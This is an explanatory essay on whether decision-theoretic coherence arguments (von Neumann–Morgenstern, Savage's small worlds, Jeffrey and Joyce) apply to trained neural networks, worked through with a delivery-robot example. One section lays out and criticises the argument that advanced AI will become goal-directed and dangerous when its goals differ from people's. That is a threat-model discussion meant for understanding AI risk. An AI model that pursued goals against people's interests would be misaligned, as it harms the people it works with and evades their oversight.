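# The Choice of State Space in Coherence Arguments about Trained Networks

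## What coherence arguments claim, and what they need

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the formal study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. They conclude that an agent that never throws away something it values must act as if it assigned a number to every possible outcome and always chose the option with the highest average number. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed these arguments with people in mind. Around 2008, writers on AI safety began using them to predict what very capable AI systems will do. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the best-known presentation for that audience.

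The prediction is about the neural networks that training produces. Such a network is a function that takes an input and returns an action, or a probability for each of several actions. It doesn't come with a list of outcomes, so calling it coherent raises the question of which outcomes it is coherent about and who chose them.

### A delivery robot

A trained network might steer a small robot that carries parcels from a depot to a house, using camera images and battery gauge readings. The robot's *history* at any moment is the full sequence of images, readings and actions up to then. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes this rule as π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. In terms of behavior, the policy is all that training produces. A *world state* describes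 the world at one time ("parcel at the front door, six units of charge left") without recording how it came about.

Two roads lead to the house. The long road is always open and leaves the robot with six units of charge. The short road crosses a bridge that floods one day in five. On a dry day the robot arrives with eight units; on a wet one it has to turn back and arrives with two. A decision theorist would call the short road a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes: eight units with probability 0.8, two units with probability 0.2. The long road is a lottery as well, if a dull one, with all its probability on six. A *utility function* u gives each outcome ω a number, and the *expected utility* of a lottery L is the sum of those numbers, each weighted by its probability:

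EU(L) = Σ L(ω) · u(ω)

If utility equals charge, the short road has an expected utility of 0.8 · 8 + 0.2 · 2 = 6.8, compared with 6 for the long road. But a nearly flat battery may be much worse than its charge alone would indicate. If eight units are worth 10, six units 9 and two units 0, the short road's expected utility is 8 and the long road's is 9. Taking the long road is therefore consistent with expected utility maximization, and only narrows down which utilities fit the robot's choice.

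### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Why suppose that any utilities fit at all? The classical answer is a *representation theorem*, a proof that some utility function describes any preferences that obey certain axioms. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous one in 1944. In Levine's statement it starts from a finite set of outcomes and a relation ≽ between lotteries on that set, where L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M. Write L ≻ M if the agent strictly prefers L. There are four axioms:

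- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N. A good enough chance of the best beats the middle option, and the middle option beats a bad enough chance of it.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N for every lottery N and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides changes nothing.

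For any preferences that satisfy all four there is a function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). This function is unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that the functions that represent the same preferences in this way are exactly those of the form au + b, with a greater than zero. Doubling the robot's utilities and adding five gives 25, 23 and 5. The short road then scores 21 and the long road 23, so the robot still chooses the long road. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that such changes preserve the ratios between differences in utility. On either scale, the difference in utility between six units and eight is one ninth of the difference between two units and six.

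Continuity shows how choices determine the utilities. Suppose the robot can choose between six units for certain and a gamble that yields eight units with probability p and two units otherwise. With the utilities above, it switches to the gamble when p passes 0.9, which places the utility of six units nine tenths of the way from that of two units to that of eight. To find this switching point, an observer needs a series of choices between options that neither road provides.

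### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities for granted. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, derives them from preferences, along with the utilities. A *state* in Savage's sense is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, so that it settles what each act leads to. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that attaches a consequence to each state. Savage's own illustration is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell:

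| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Two states and six consequences allow 6² = 36 functions, and the cook can perform three of them. Savage's theorem requires the cook to have preferences over the other 33 too. One of these yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten and a ruined bowl if it is good. Six others are *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in either state, and Savage uses them to define what it means to prefer one consequence to another. Thoma counts constant acts among the most controversial parts of the theory, because there has to be an act that makes the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes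 tomorrow, and the agent has to rank it.

Savage derives a probability function over states and a utility function over consequences from preferences that satisfy his postulates. The utility function is again unique up to scale and zero point. A postulate based on what he calls the "sure-thing principle" plays the role of the independence axiom. By this principle, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats were, should buy it without waiting for the result.

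Savage's framework also covers policies. He treats what looks like a chain of decisions as a single decision, the choice of a plan that provides for every contingency. For example, "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" is one act. By the same reasoning, the robot's entire policy is one act.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

Why should anyone obey the axioms? The usual defense is that breaking them costs something.

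A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with minus a payment. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. It will pay a little to swap the apple for the quince, a little more to swap the quince for the pear, and more again to get back the apple. An agent that foresees the whole series will stop after one swap, but the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a different sequence of offers that extracts a penny even from an agent with perfect foresight.

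A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry, loses 20 cents either way. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is safe from every Dutch book exactly when its probability assessments fit some well-defined probability measure. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this theorem to AI models.

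Both devices reveal a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other available strategy never does worse and, in at least one situation, certainly does better. "Better" and "worse" are judged by the agent's own values, so nobody can detect a dominated strategy without some idea of what the agent values.

### What a policy leaves open

A policy provides much less than these theorems require. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a ranking of every lottery on a fixed set of outcomes, and three outcomes are enough to make infinitely many lotteries. Savage starts from a ranking of every act. Levine's formalism combines the robot's policy with a world-model, which gives the probability of each hidden state and observation given what went before. Multiplying these probabilities by the policy's probabilities for each action gives a probability for every complete run of states, observations and actions.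 The policy and world-model together therefore define a single lottery, not a preference relation over all lotteries.

A defender of coherence arguments can fairly reply that a policy covers every possible history, including those in which somebody offers the robot a choice between six units for certain and a gamble on eight. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats a preference for A over B as a disposition to choose A when the choice is between the two. On that reading, a policy contains many preferences. But to combine them into one ranking, someone has to decide that six units offered on Monday and six units offered on Tuesday, after a different history, are the same outcome, because the policy consists only of histories and actions and doesn't specify which options are the same.

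Savage faced a related difficulty. A person who picks one act over another may prefer it, or she may be indifferent and have picked it only because she had to pick something. His test is to add a tiny bonus to every consequence of the act she passed over and see whether her choice changes. He concedes that the test partly begs the question, since the tester must already know what counts as a bonus. A few cents will probably do for a human subject, but it is much less obvious what would count as a bonus for a trained network.

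The shortage is worse in a deterministic world. Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that an observer there never sees the agent choose between lotteries, only one history over another, so continuity and independence have nothing to apply to. Transitivity still applies, but a ranking that puts the chosen history first satisfies it.

Preferences may be something inside the network, distinct from its behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends this idea by comparing two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily passing the time. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the car leave for the other's destination. Both cars look parked from the outside, but only the second couple have a conflict to resolve, and their car will probably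 move in the long run. The comparison makes it plausible that a preference is more than a pattern of behavior, but anyone making the argument then has to find the preferences inside the network and say what they are about. AI Impacts concedes that coherence arguments have no force for a system with no preferences of the relevant type.

In practice, researchers specify the outcomes themselves, which is a legitimate way to model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies Savage's theory to a customer-service agent that can refund purchases. Each outcome is an amount of money paired with the label "policy OK" or "policy NO", and the preferences are those of the human the agent serves. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) begins with a set of final outcomes at the ends of decision trees and correctly adds that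 expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of them. *Revealed Rationality* uses a different domain for each theorem it borrows: probability assessments, choices from budget sets, and choices of portfolio.

### Three candidate outcome spaces

The *outcome space* is the set of things over which utilities are defined. A trained network has at least three candidate outcome spaces, and the robot example shows how they can conflict.

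Suppose the robot can reach the house from the north or the south, and picks a door when it arrives. After that, it records only one image of the door and the gauge. When it arrives from the north, it leaves the parcel at the front door and ends with four units of charge, although the back door would have left it with five. When it arrives from the south, it uses the back door and ends with four units, although the front door would have left it with five.

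*World states.* Let an outcome be a door and a level of charge at the end of the trip, and suppose that more charge is better if the door is the same. The choice after the northern approach then requires u(front, 4) ≥ u(back, 5), and the choice after the southern approach requires u(back, 4) ≥ u(front, 5). Put together:

u(front, 5) > u(front, 4) ≥ u(back, 5) > u(back, 4) ≥ u(front, 5)

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so it requires that number to be greater than itself. No utility function can satisfy this, so the robot is incoherent. The verdict depends on the assumption about charge as well as on the list of outcomes, since a robot that preferred flat batteries would count as coherent.

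If an outcome is an observation history, meaning everything that the camera and the gauge recorded on the way, then "front door after the northern road" and "front door after the southern road" are different outcomes with separate utilities. The chain no longer leads to a contradiction, so the same robot, making the same choices, is coherent. But Levine describes a class of agents whose utility depends only on observations and is a sum with one term for each observation. Under such a sum, the images of each road add the same amount to both of the options that follow it, and the contradiction returns.

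*Histories that include the agent's own actions.* Suppose that the robot also spends a unit of charge flashing a lamp that its camera cannot pick up. With and without the flash, the record is the same except for the gauge. If more charge is better, other things equal, then the flash is a pure waste for any utility over observation histories. Once the robot's actions belong to the outcome, the flash may be worth a unit of charge in itself, and the charge of waste lapses. (At this level of detail, by a short construction that Shah gives, every policy whatever maximizes some utility function.)

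The choice of outcome space could matter a good deal. With a coarse space, the axioms rule out some behavior, but only on the assumption that the omitted details don't matter to the agent. A finer space doesn't need that assumption, but the axioms then rule out less. Savage recognized that anyone applying his theory has to ask "which world to use". He thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, though he preferred small ones for practical work.

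### The argument about advanced AI

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, sketched the argument in 2008, by Bales's account, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed it. Versions differ in wording. Drawn together from Bales, Grace and *there are no coherence theorems*, the argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, then in some situations the agent will give up something it values and get nothing for it. *(An outcome space enters here.)*
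2. Advanced AI will avoid such losses, because developers, training and competition all work against them.
3. So the preferences of advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, or come close.
4. So, by a representation theorem, advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility.
5. To maximize expected utility is to be *goal-directed*, that is, to act so as to bring about certain results in the world.
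6. Very capable goal-directed agents are dangerous if their goals differ from those of people.

Critics have disputed several of these steps for reasons that have little to do with outcome spaces. Bales denies that every agent that violates an axiom faces a sure loss. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of disaster and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss. He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every exploitable pattern. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet competition has not eliminated boards. Shah grants a weaker claim than step 2, which is that people should not expect to notice failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent, since the agent could notice them too.

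Step 1 depends on the outcome space, because "something it values" and "nothing for it" make sense only relative to a list of what there is to value. Whether the robot with two doors wastes charge depends on which list is used. Steps 2 to 4 work with whichever list was used in step 1. Step 5 is about results in the world, so it requires the outcomes to be world states, or something close to them. A utility function over the robot's own lamp flashes would satisfy step 4 without making the robot goal-directed in any ordinary sense. The argument therefore needs a single outcome space that works for steps 1 through 5.

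Grace, who defends a weaker, probabilistic form of the argument, expects that there will usually be a suitable state space. She suggests that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and that pressure toward coherence will make those concerns more consistent without replacing them. This is a conjecture about what networks acquire in training, which the theorems do not cover.

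## Savage's car buyer: a decision cut out of a larger one

Savage ran into the problem of choosing an outcome space when he applied his theory to an ordinary purchase. A man called Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money and go without a car. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain outcomes, so Jones only has to decide which he likes best.

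None of the three is really certain. The convertible is fragile, and it will be worth the trouble only if Jones arranges a long vacation somewhere warm and scenic. If someone in his family is about to fall ill and he needs cash, he will regret buying either car. If high inflation is coming, almost any durable good will be better than a thousand dollars. Savage's theory needs consequences that are sure experiences of the person deciding, and he doubted that anything in real life comes close to that. He therefore treated uncertain things as sure, and tried to work out when this is safe.

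### Building the small world

Savage starts from the opposite extreme, in which a person makes only one decision in a lifetime: how to live. He calls this the *grand world* and says he discusses it "tongue in cheek". Each of its states settles everything the person cares about. A grand-world consequence is a number that measures how well things turn out, and a grand-world act assigns one to every state. The person has a probability measure P over the states and prefers acts with a higher expected value, written E.

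A *small world* is a simplified problem cut out of the grand one. To build it, an analyst sorts the grand-world states into groups and treats each group as a single small-world state. In a world of a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each possible condition of the other eleven. The analyst also chooses a finite list of prizes as the small world's consequences. Each prize is itself a grand-world act. "Own the convertible", for example, has a high value in states where Jones gets his vacation and a low value in states where he needs the money for a hospital bill.

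A small-world act assigns a prize to every small-world state, as a lottery ticket does. Savage imagines tickets that may win Jones the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. To find out what a ticket is worth in some grand-world state, look up the group that contains the state, then the prize that the ticket gives for that group, and then the value of that prize in that state. Every ticket therefore corresponds to exactly one grand-world act, and Jones ranks the tickets as he ranks those acts. (A cash prize is more like a chance to choose among many acts, since money buys different things. Savage lets the best of them stand for the prize.)

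Savage could not state rules for choosing a small world. He thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience, and that people mostly agree on it in practice.

### Which postulates carry over

Suppose that Jones's preferences in the grand world satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates. His preferences among tickets may still break some of them:

| Postulate | What it requires | Does it carry over? |
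|---|---|---|
| P1 | The person can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive | Yes |
| P2 | If two acts agree outside some event, the choice between them doesn't depend on what they agree on there | Yes |
| P3 | Learning that an event has occurred doesn't change the ranking of the prizes, unless the person considered the event virtually impossible | Not always |
| P4 | Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize | Not always, though it does if there are at most two prizes |
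| P5 | At least one prize is strictly better than another | Not always |
| P6 | If one act is strictly better than another, the states divide into events so improbable that changing the prize on any one of them would not upset the preference | Not always |
| P7 | A stronger form of the sure-thing principle, which matters for acts with infinitely many consequences | Yes, because the list of prizes is finite |

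P3 can fail for someone whose preferences are reasonable. Savage gives the example of a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was not going to be near water. If the consequences are owning the suit and owning the racket, she violates P3. Savage answers that buying something is an act, and that the consequences are such things as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. News about the picnic doesn't change how she ranks those. So an observer who treats possessions as the consequences will find a fault in her preferences that disappears when experiences are used instead.

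P1 is more robust, because a cycle among tickets would also be a cycle among grand-world acts, and dividing the states more finely would not remove it. This holds only if a prize stands for the same grand-world act every time it appears. The delivery robot's "front door, four units of charge" stood for different things after the northern road and after the southern one, so a finer description could remove the robot's contradiction.

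Savage thought the failures of P3 to P6 were manageable. In his view, it is not overwhelmingly difficult to fit any small world into a somewhat larger one that satisfies all seven postulates.

### Right choices, wrong probabilities

A small world that satisfies the postulates may still be misleading. When the postulates hold, Jones's preferences among tickets determine a probability for every small-world event and a utility for every prize. Savage also wants the probabilities to agree with P, and the expected value of each prize to serve as its utility. If both conditions hold, the small world is a *microcosm*. If it satisfies the postulates but may fail these conditions, it is a *pseudo-microcosm*.

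Savage works out the implied probabilities of any pseudo-microcosm explicitly. Let h be a better prize and g a worse one. The implied probability of an event B is

Q(B) = E(h − g | B) · P(B) / E(h − g)

The denominator is the average advantage of h over g, and the numerator is the part of that advantage that comes from states in B. Q(B) is therefore B's share of Jones's average gain from getting the better prize, h, instead of g. It equals P(B) only if the average advantage of h over g is the same in B as it is overall.

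Suppose that Jones's employer is about to send him either to a warm place or to a cold one, and that he considers the two equally likely. The convertible is worth 9 to him in the warm place and 3 in the cold one. Having no car is worth 0 in both. On average the convertible is worth ½ · 9 + ½ · 3 = 6, so

Q(warm) = (9 · ½) / 6 = 0.75

An observer could arrive at this number by offering Jones two tickets. One wins the convertible if the posting is warm, and is worth 4.5 to him. The other wins it if a ball drawn from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100 is n or lower, and is worth 6n/100. Jones switches to the urn ticket when n passes 75. If the observer assumes that the convertible has one fixed value, she will conclude that Jones thinks a warm posting is 75% likely, when he actually thinks it is 50% likely.

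The example has only two postings, so it does not satisfy P6, which requires infinitely many states. Adding a spinner that can stop anywhere on a dial, independently of the posting, would supply them without changing the result. Savage's own, more abstract example already has infinitely many states. Its grand-world states are the points of a square, its small-world states are the vertical lines across it, and every prize is a multiple of one positive function. Q agrees with P only if that function has the same average on every line.

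The utilities survive, which Savage found somewhat surprising. Add a sedan that is worth 6 in the warm place and 2 in the cold one, or 4 on average, and compare two tickets:

| Ticket | True expected value | Using average values and Q(warm) = 0.75 | Using average values and P(warm) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible if warm, sedan if cold | ½ · 9 + ½ · 2 = 5.5 | 0.75 · 6 + 0.25 · 4 = 5.5 | 5 |
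| Sedan if warm, convertible if cold | ½ · 6 + ½ · 3 = 4.5 | 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 6 = 4.5 | 5 |

The wrong probability gives the right value for each ticket, whereas Jones's real probability gives 5 for each, which incorrectly implies that he would be indifferent between them.

This works only because the sedan, like the convertible, is worth three times as much in the warm place. If the sedan were worth 5 in both places, Jones would prefer the convertible on average but would prefer the sedan once he knew that the posting was cold, contrary to P3. If it were worth 2 in both places, he would rather bet on a warm posting when the prize was the convertible but would not care which way he bet when the prize was the sedan, contrary to P4. In a pseudo-microcosm, the difference in value between any two prizes has to be divided among the states in the same proportions, which is unlikely to happen by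 accident with varied prizes. An observer who tries many kinds of prize therefore has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong, but she may well blame Jones and call him incoherent.

### Reading beliefs off a policy

Jones's choices among tickets do not separate how likely he thinks a warm posting is from how much more he would enjoy the car there. Three men with quite different beliefs would choose in the same way:

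| Probability of a warm posting | Value of convertible if warm | Value of convertible if cold | Implied probability of a warm posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |

For each of them, the warm place contributes 4.5 to the expected value of the car and the cold place contributes 1.5.

The same can happen with a trained network. Suppose that the delivery robot's policy is exactly right for a bridge that floods one day in five. An observer offers it bets in which the prize is one extra unit of charge, and that unit is worth three times as much on a flooded day, when the robot has to turn back. The implied probability of a flood is

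(0.2 · 3) / (0.2 · 3 + 0.8 · 1) = 3/7

or about 43%. The observer would say that the robot badly overestimates the risk of floods, although there is nothing wrong with its policy. For predicting how the robot will choose among further bets of this kind, 43% is the right number to use. It is the wrong number for deciding whether to rebuild the bridge, or for predicting bets with a prize that is worth the same in all weathers. Probabilities elicited from language models by means of bets are open to the same doubt whenever the value of the stakes may depend on the event.

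*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that representations that determine the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent. It thus opposes the sort of view on which a belief is nothing more than its contribution to choice, which would leave no further fact for the observer to get wrong. The differences between the three men matter, because if they were offered a prize with the same value in both places, the first would not care which posting he bet on and the other two would bet on the warm one. But the observer can't use this as a test unless she knows which prize has the same value in both places, and she can't learn that from their choices among tickets for the convertible.

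Even in a larger world, a representation theorem yields a single probability measure only after someone has decided which outcomes have the same value in every state. A different decision can yield a different measure that fits the same preferences equally well.

### Looking for a test

Savage thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm. A small world that satisfies the postulates is a microcosm if it has two prizes of different value such that the average gap between them is the same given any event. Two true grand-world consequences of different value would pass this test, because their values never vary. But identifying such consequences means taking the grand world seriously, which Savage was reluctant to do. He credits a conversation with Francesco Brambilla with making him confront the problem. He ended up without a criterion anyone could apply in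 practice, and considered this "ground for caution".

Savage felt sure about some cases. The number drawn in a lottery usually affects a person's life only through the prizes, so a car is worth the same whichever number is drawn. A posting to another climate is different because it affects what the car is worth as well as who wins it.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions under which the best option in a small world is also part of the best plan in the large one. Let V be the utility of the things the person has considered and W the utility of the things she hasn't. Total utility must have the form

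U = V + W + kVW

for some constant k, with 1 + kV and 1 + kW always positive. In addition, the uncertain events that she has considered must be independent of those that she hasn't. If k is zero, utility is a plain sum and independence isn't needed. Their example of a nonzero k is a person who cares about money and whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't change as she gets richer.

Under these conditions, a homeowner in Houston could decide whether to buy flood insurance without thinking about her job. If the same hurricane might flood her house and close her workplace, the two events are not independent, and the small-world answer may be wrong when k is nonzero.

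This is useful, but it doesn't provide the test Savage was missing. The conditions protect the person's choice, but Savage was worried about the person's probabilities, and the Jones example shows that choices can be right when the probabilities are wrong. Checking the conditions also requires knowledge of the things she hasn't considered. An outsider who knows more than she does could check them. The developer of a simple simulated environment might know enough to do this for a network trained there, but probably not once the network is working somewhere else.

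### Are small worlds found or made?

So far the grand world has been the standard for judging a small one. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, emphasizes instead that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use inside them. On his account, an expected-utility analysis is only an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The comparison is not always convincing, and sometimes other arguments are better. It is very convincing for the lottery drum and much less so for Jones's posting. If Shafer is right, two analysts could build different small worlds for the same trained network without either being mistaken, and each would have to defend the comparison to a game of chance.

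Experiments show that people often violate Savage's postulates. Defenders usually say that this doesn't matter because the postulates are about how people should choose, and Savage himself used them mainly to check his own decisions. Shafer also disputes this defense. He argues that the case for following the postulates relies heavily on assumptions that those experiments have refuted.

Binmore sets a stricter limit in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), where he maintains that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds. Savage's son agrees in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). Binmore compares people who apply the theory everywhere to flat-earthers, because Euclid's geometry works well for a triangle in a field but badly for one that covers a continent.

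His explanation is that the axioms require only consistency, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. A person's consistent judgments deserve some trust because she has first imagined every piece of information that might reach her, asked what she would then believe, and adjusted her gut feelings until everything fit. (Savage revised his own answers this way after learning that his choices in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais broke his axioms.) She can do this only if she can survey the possibilities in advance, and in fields such as science nobody can. Newton had no reason to explore the idea that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add up.

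Binmore supports his reading by saying that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. This stretches the text a little, because Savage applies those words to taking the proverb "look before you leap" to its extreme and planning a whole life in every detail, which he says no human being could do. He then uses the grand world as the standard for judging small ones, which would be odd if he thought the axioms lost their force in the grand world. It seems more likely that he restricted the theory to small worlds because human minds are limited.

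Binmore thinks that even a mind with much more computing power would not escape this problem, because large worlds by their nature exceed anyone's capacity to explore them. He makes an exception for games, which he says are small worlds almost by definition. Savage, however, listed chess, along with picnics, among the things that people cannot plan in full.

### Prizes that cannot occur

Savage's theorem also requires, for every consequence, a constant act that produces it in every state, even in states that rule it out. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, describe a traveller who chooses the plane over the train and finds at the airport that her flight is canceled. "Arrived by plane" cannot happen in that state, but the theory requires her to rank an act that produces it there. Savage's cook likewise has to weigh the miracle of a good six-egg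 omelet made with a rotten egg on a par with real possibilities, not just imagine it.

Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided that the person prefers one to the other. The better one is assigned a utility of 1 and the worse one a utility of 0. Preferences among bets with these two prizes determine the probabilities. Other utilities then follow from comparisons within the events where the outcomes are possible, so the person never has to imagine an outcome in an event that rules it out. Suppose that the flight has a 0.8 chance of running, and that the traveller is indifferent between two acts. In the first, the traveller arrives by plane if the flight runs. The second pays the better prize on a part of that event with a probability of 0.6. Both give the worse prize otherwise. Arriving by plane then has a utility of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

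The method covers only acts with finitely many outcomes. Savage resisted that restriction because, he argued, the same reasoning would make infinite sets irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu answer that he was trying to provide a foundation for personal probability, a philosophical project that needs only finite acts.

This is more plausible, since the traveller and the cook no longer have to rank impossibilities. But the probabilities now depend on the two constant acts that remain. If an observer chooses "convertible" and "no car", she will conclude that Jones thinks a warm posting is 75% likely. Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't use constant acts, though Gaifman and Liu think it has other serious problems.

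### Outcomes the agent has not thought of

Savage builds a small world by ignoring distinctions between states, and would leave out a state only if the person considered it virtually impossible. Real agents miss distinctions and states for other reasons, such as never having thought of them. *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich 2018) describes a planner deciding where to build a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's set of states is too coarse if it treats a tsunami as a single possibility, without distinguishing the directions it might come from, and incomplete if the planner never thinks of a tsunami at all. The set of outcomes can also be too coarse or incomplete.

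Describing outcomes more coarsely can even change which acts are constant. A ticket that gives Jones the sedan after a warm posting and the convertible after a cold one has two possible consequences if the outcomes distinguish the cars, but it is a constant act if the only outcomes are "car" and "no car".

According to Dietrich, the states and outcomes may be an observer's hypothesis about how the agent sees the world, based on how the options were presented, the agent's own reports, its choices, or the modeller's common sense. Or they may be the concepts the agent really has, which the observer may not know. Dietrich says that Savage had the agent's own concepts in mind, while mainstream economists prefer the observer's hypothesis because it keeps everything observable. Anyone making a coherence argument about a trained network needs to specify which they mean. An observer's list is easy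 to write down, but a violation of P3 may then result from a fault in the list. Using the network's own concepts would avoid that problem, if it has any and someone can find them.

Dietrich also proves a version of Savage's theorem for an agent whose awareness changes. When it does, the utilities of outcomes the agent already recognized may change only in scale and zero point, and the probabilities of events it already recognized keep the same ratios to one another. A further rule requires that enough probabilities never change. Suppose it occurs to Jones for the first time that his employer may dismiss him, and he gives this a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the warm and cold postings then fall from 0.5 each to 0.4 each, and the sedan's utility remains two thirds of the way from that of no car to that of the convertible.

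Binmore would not accept that the rule about probabilities always holds. He thinks that someone who discovers a possibility she had not explored may reasonably reverse her view of which of two familiar events is more likely. Once Jones has thought of dismissals, he might reflect that the company is more likely to close its northern offices than its southern ones, and decide that a warm posting is now the better bet. A defender of the proportional rule could say that Jones has both widened his set of states and reconsidered evidence he already had. The rule governs only the widening, because Dietrich assumes an agent that is ideally rational apart from its limited awareness. But an observer who sees only that Jones's bets have changed can't tell the two apart.

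## A sure million dollars: Joyce on coarse and fine outcomes

Savage kept his formula and asked when a small world could be trusted. Other philosophers have changed the formula so that an act gets the same value whether its outcomes are described coarsely or finely. If that works, the choice of outcome space might matter much less than it has seemed so far.

The usual example is a guaranteed million dollars. Whoever takes it may still fall ill, or lose the money in a stock market crash or a lawsuit, and life may also go far better than expected. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) point out in *Risk writ large* that the safe million is therefore a gamble with outcomes of every possible utility. For simplicity, suppose there are only two outcomes. The million, M, has utility 12 if the economy does well and 8 if it does badly, and the economy is equally likely to do either.

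### Joyce's requirement

In Savage's theory, the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A(S))

where A(S) is the consequence of A in state S. The philosopher James Joyce argued in a 1999 book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, and again in a shorter paper, that people can't safely use this formula. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, says that it is sure to give correct values only in the grand world. People face small-world decisions, so he wants a rule that is *partition invariant*: it must give an act the same value however the possibilities are divided up. He calls this "not an optional virtue".

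Jones's car tickets show one way Savage's formula can fail. The formula gives each prize a single value, and using average values with Jones's real probabilities ranked his tickets wrongly.

The formula also fails if the states depend on the acts. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes a player, Iverson, who hates practice. Iverson reasons that he will either play well or not, and that in both cases he would rather have skipped practice. Suppose playing well is worth 10 to him and playing badly 0, practicing subtracts 1, and he thinks he has an even chance of playing well. Savage's formula then gives 4 for practicing and 5 for skipping it, because it uses the same probability of playing well for both acts, even though practice raises that probability.

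Richard Jeffrey's formula handles both cases. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, things that can be true or false, and defines the value of an act as

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A and S)

If Iverson has a 0.8 chance of playing well when he practices and a 0.3 chance when he doesn't, practicing is worth 0.8 · 9 + 0.2 · (−1) = 7 and skipping it is worth 0.3 · 10 = 3. With Jones's real probabilities, the formula gives his first ticket its true value of 5.5, because it uses the value of the convertible in a warm place, 9, instead of the convertible's average value.

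To see why merging outcomes makes no difference, suppose that S covers two finer possibilities, S₁ and S₂. The coarse outcome gets its conditional expected value:

V(A and S) = [P(S₁ | A) · V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) · V(A and S₂)] / P(S | A)

The formula for V(A) multiplies this by P(S | A), which cancels the denominator and leaves the two terms that the finer description would have contributed. If the million is treated as one outcome, it is worth ½ · 12 + ½ · 8 = 10, so a coin toss between M and a sure 9 is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 9 = 9.5. If it is treated as two outcomes, the toss is worth ¼ · 12 + ¼ · 8 + ½ · 9, which is also 9.5. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, a chapter of the 1999 book, Joyce credits Jeffrey with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds".

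However, the solution doesn't give each coarse outcome a fixed value, because the value depends on the act that leads to the outcome. If a ticket pays a million dollars only when the economy does badly, the million it pays is always worth 8, and anyone who values that prize at 10 will overpay for the ticket.

### Joyce's quarrel with Lewis

Jeffrey originally recommended choosing the act with the highest V. Joyce accepts the formula as an account of what a rational person wants to be true, but rejects it as a rule for action, because an act can have a high V merely by being a sign of something good.

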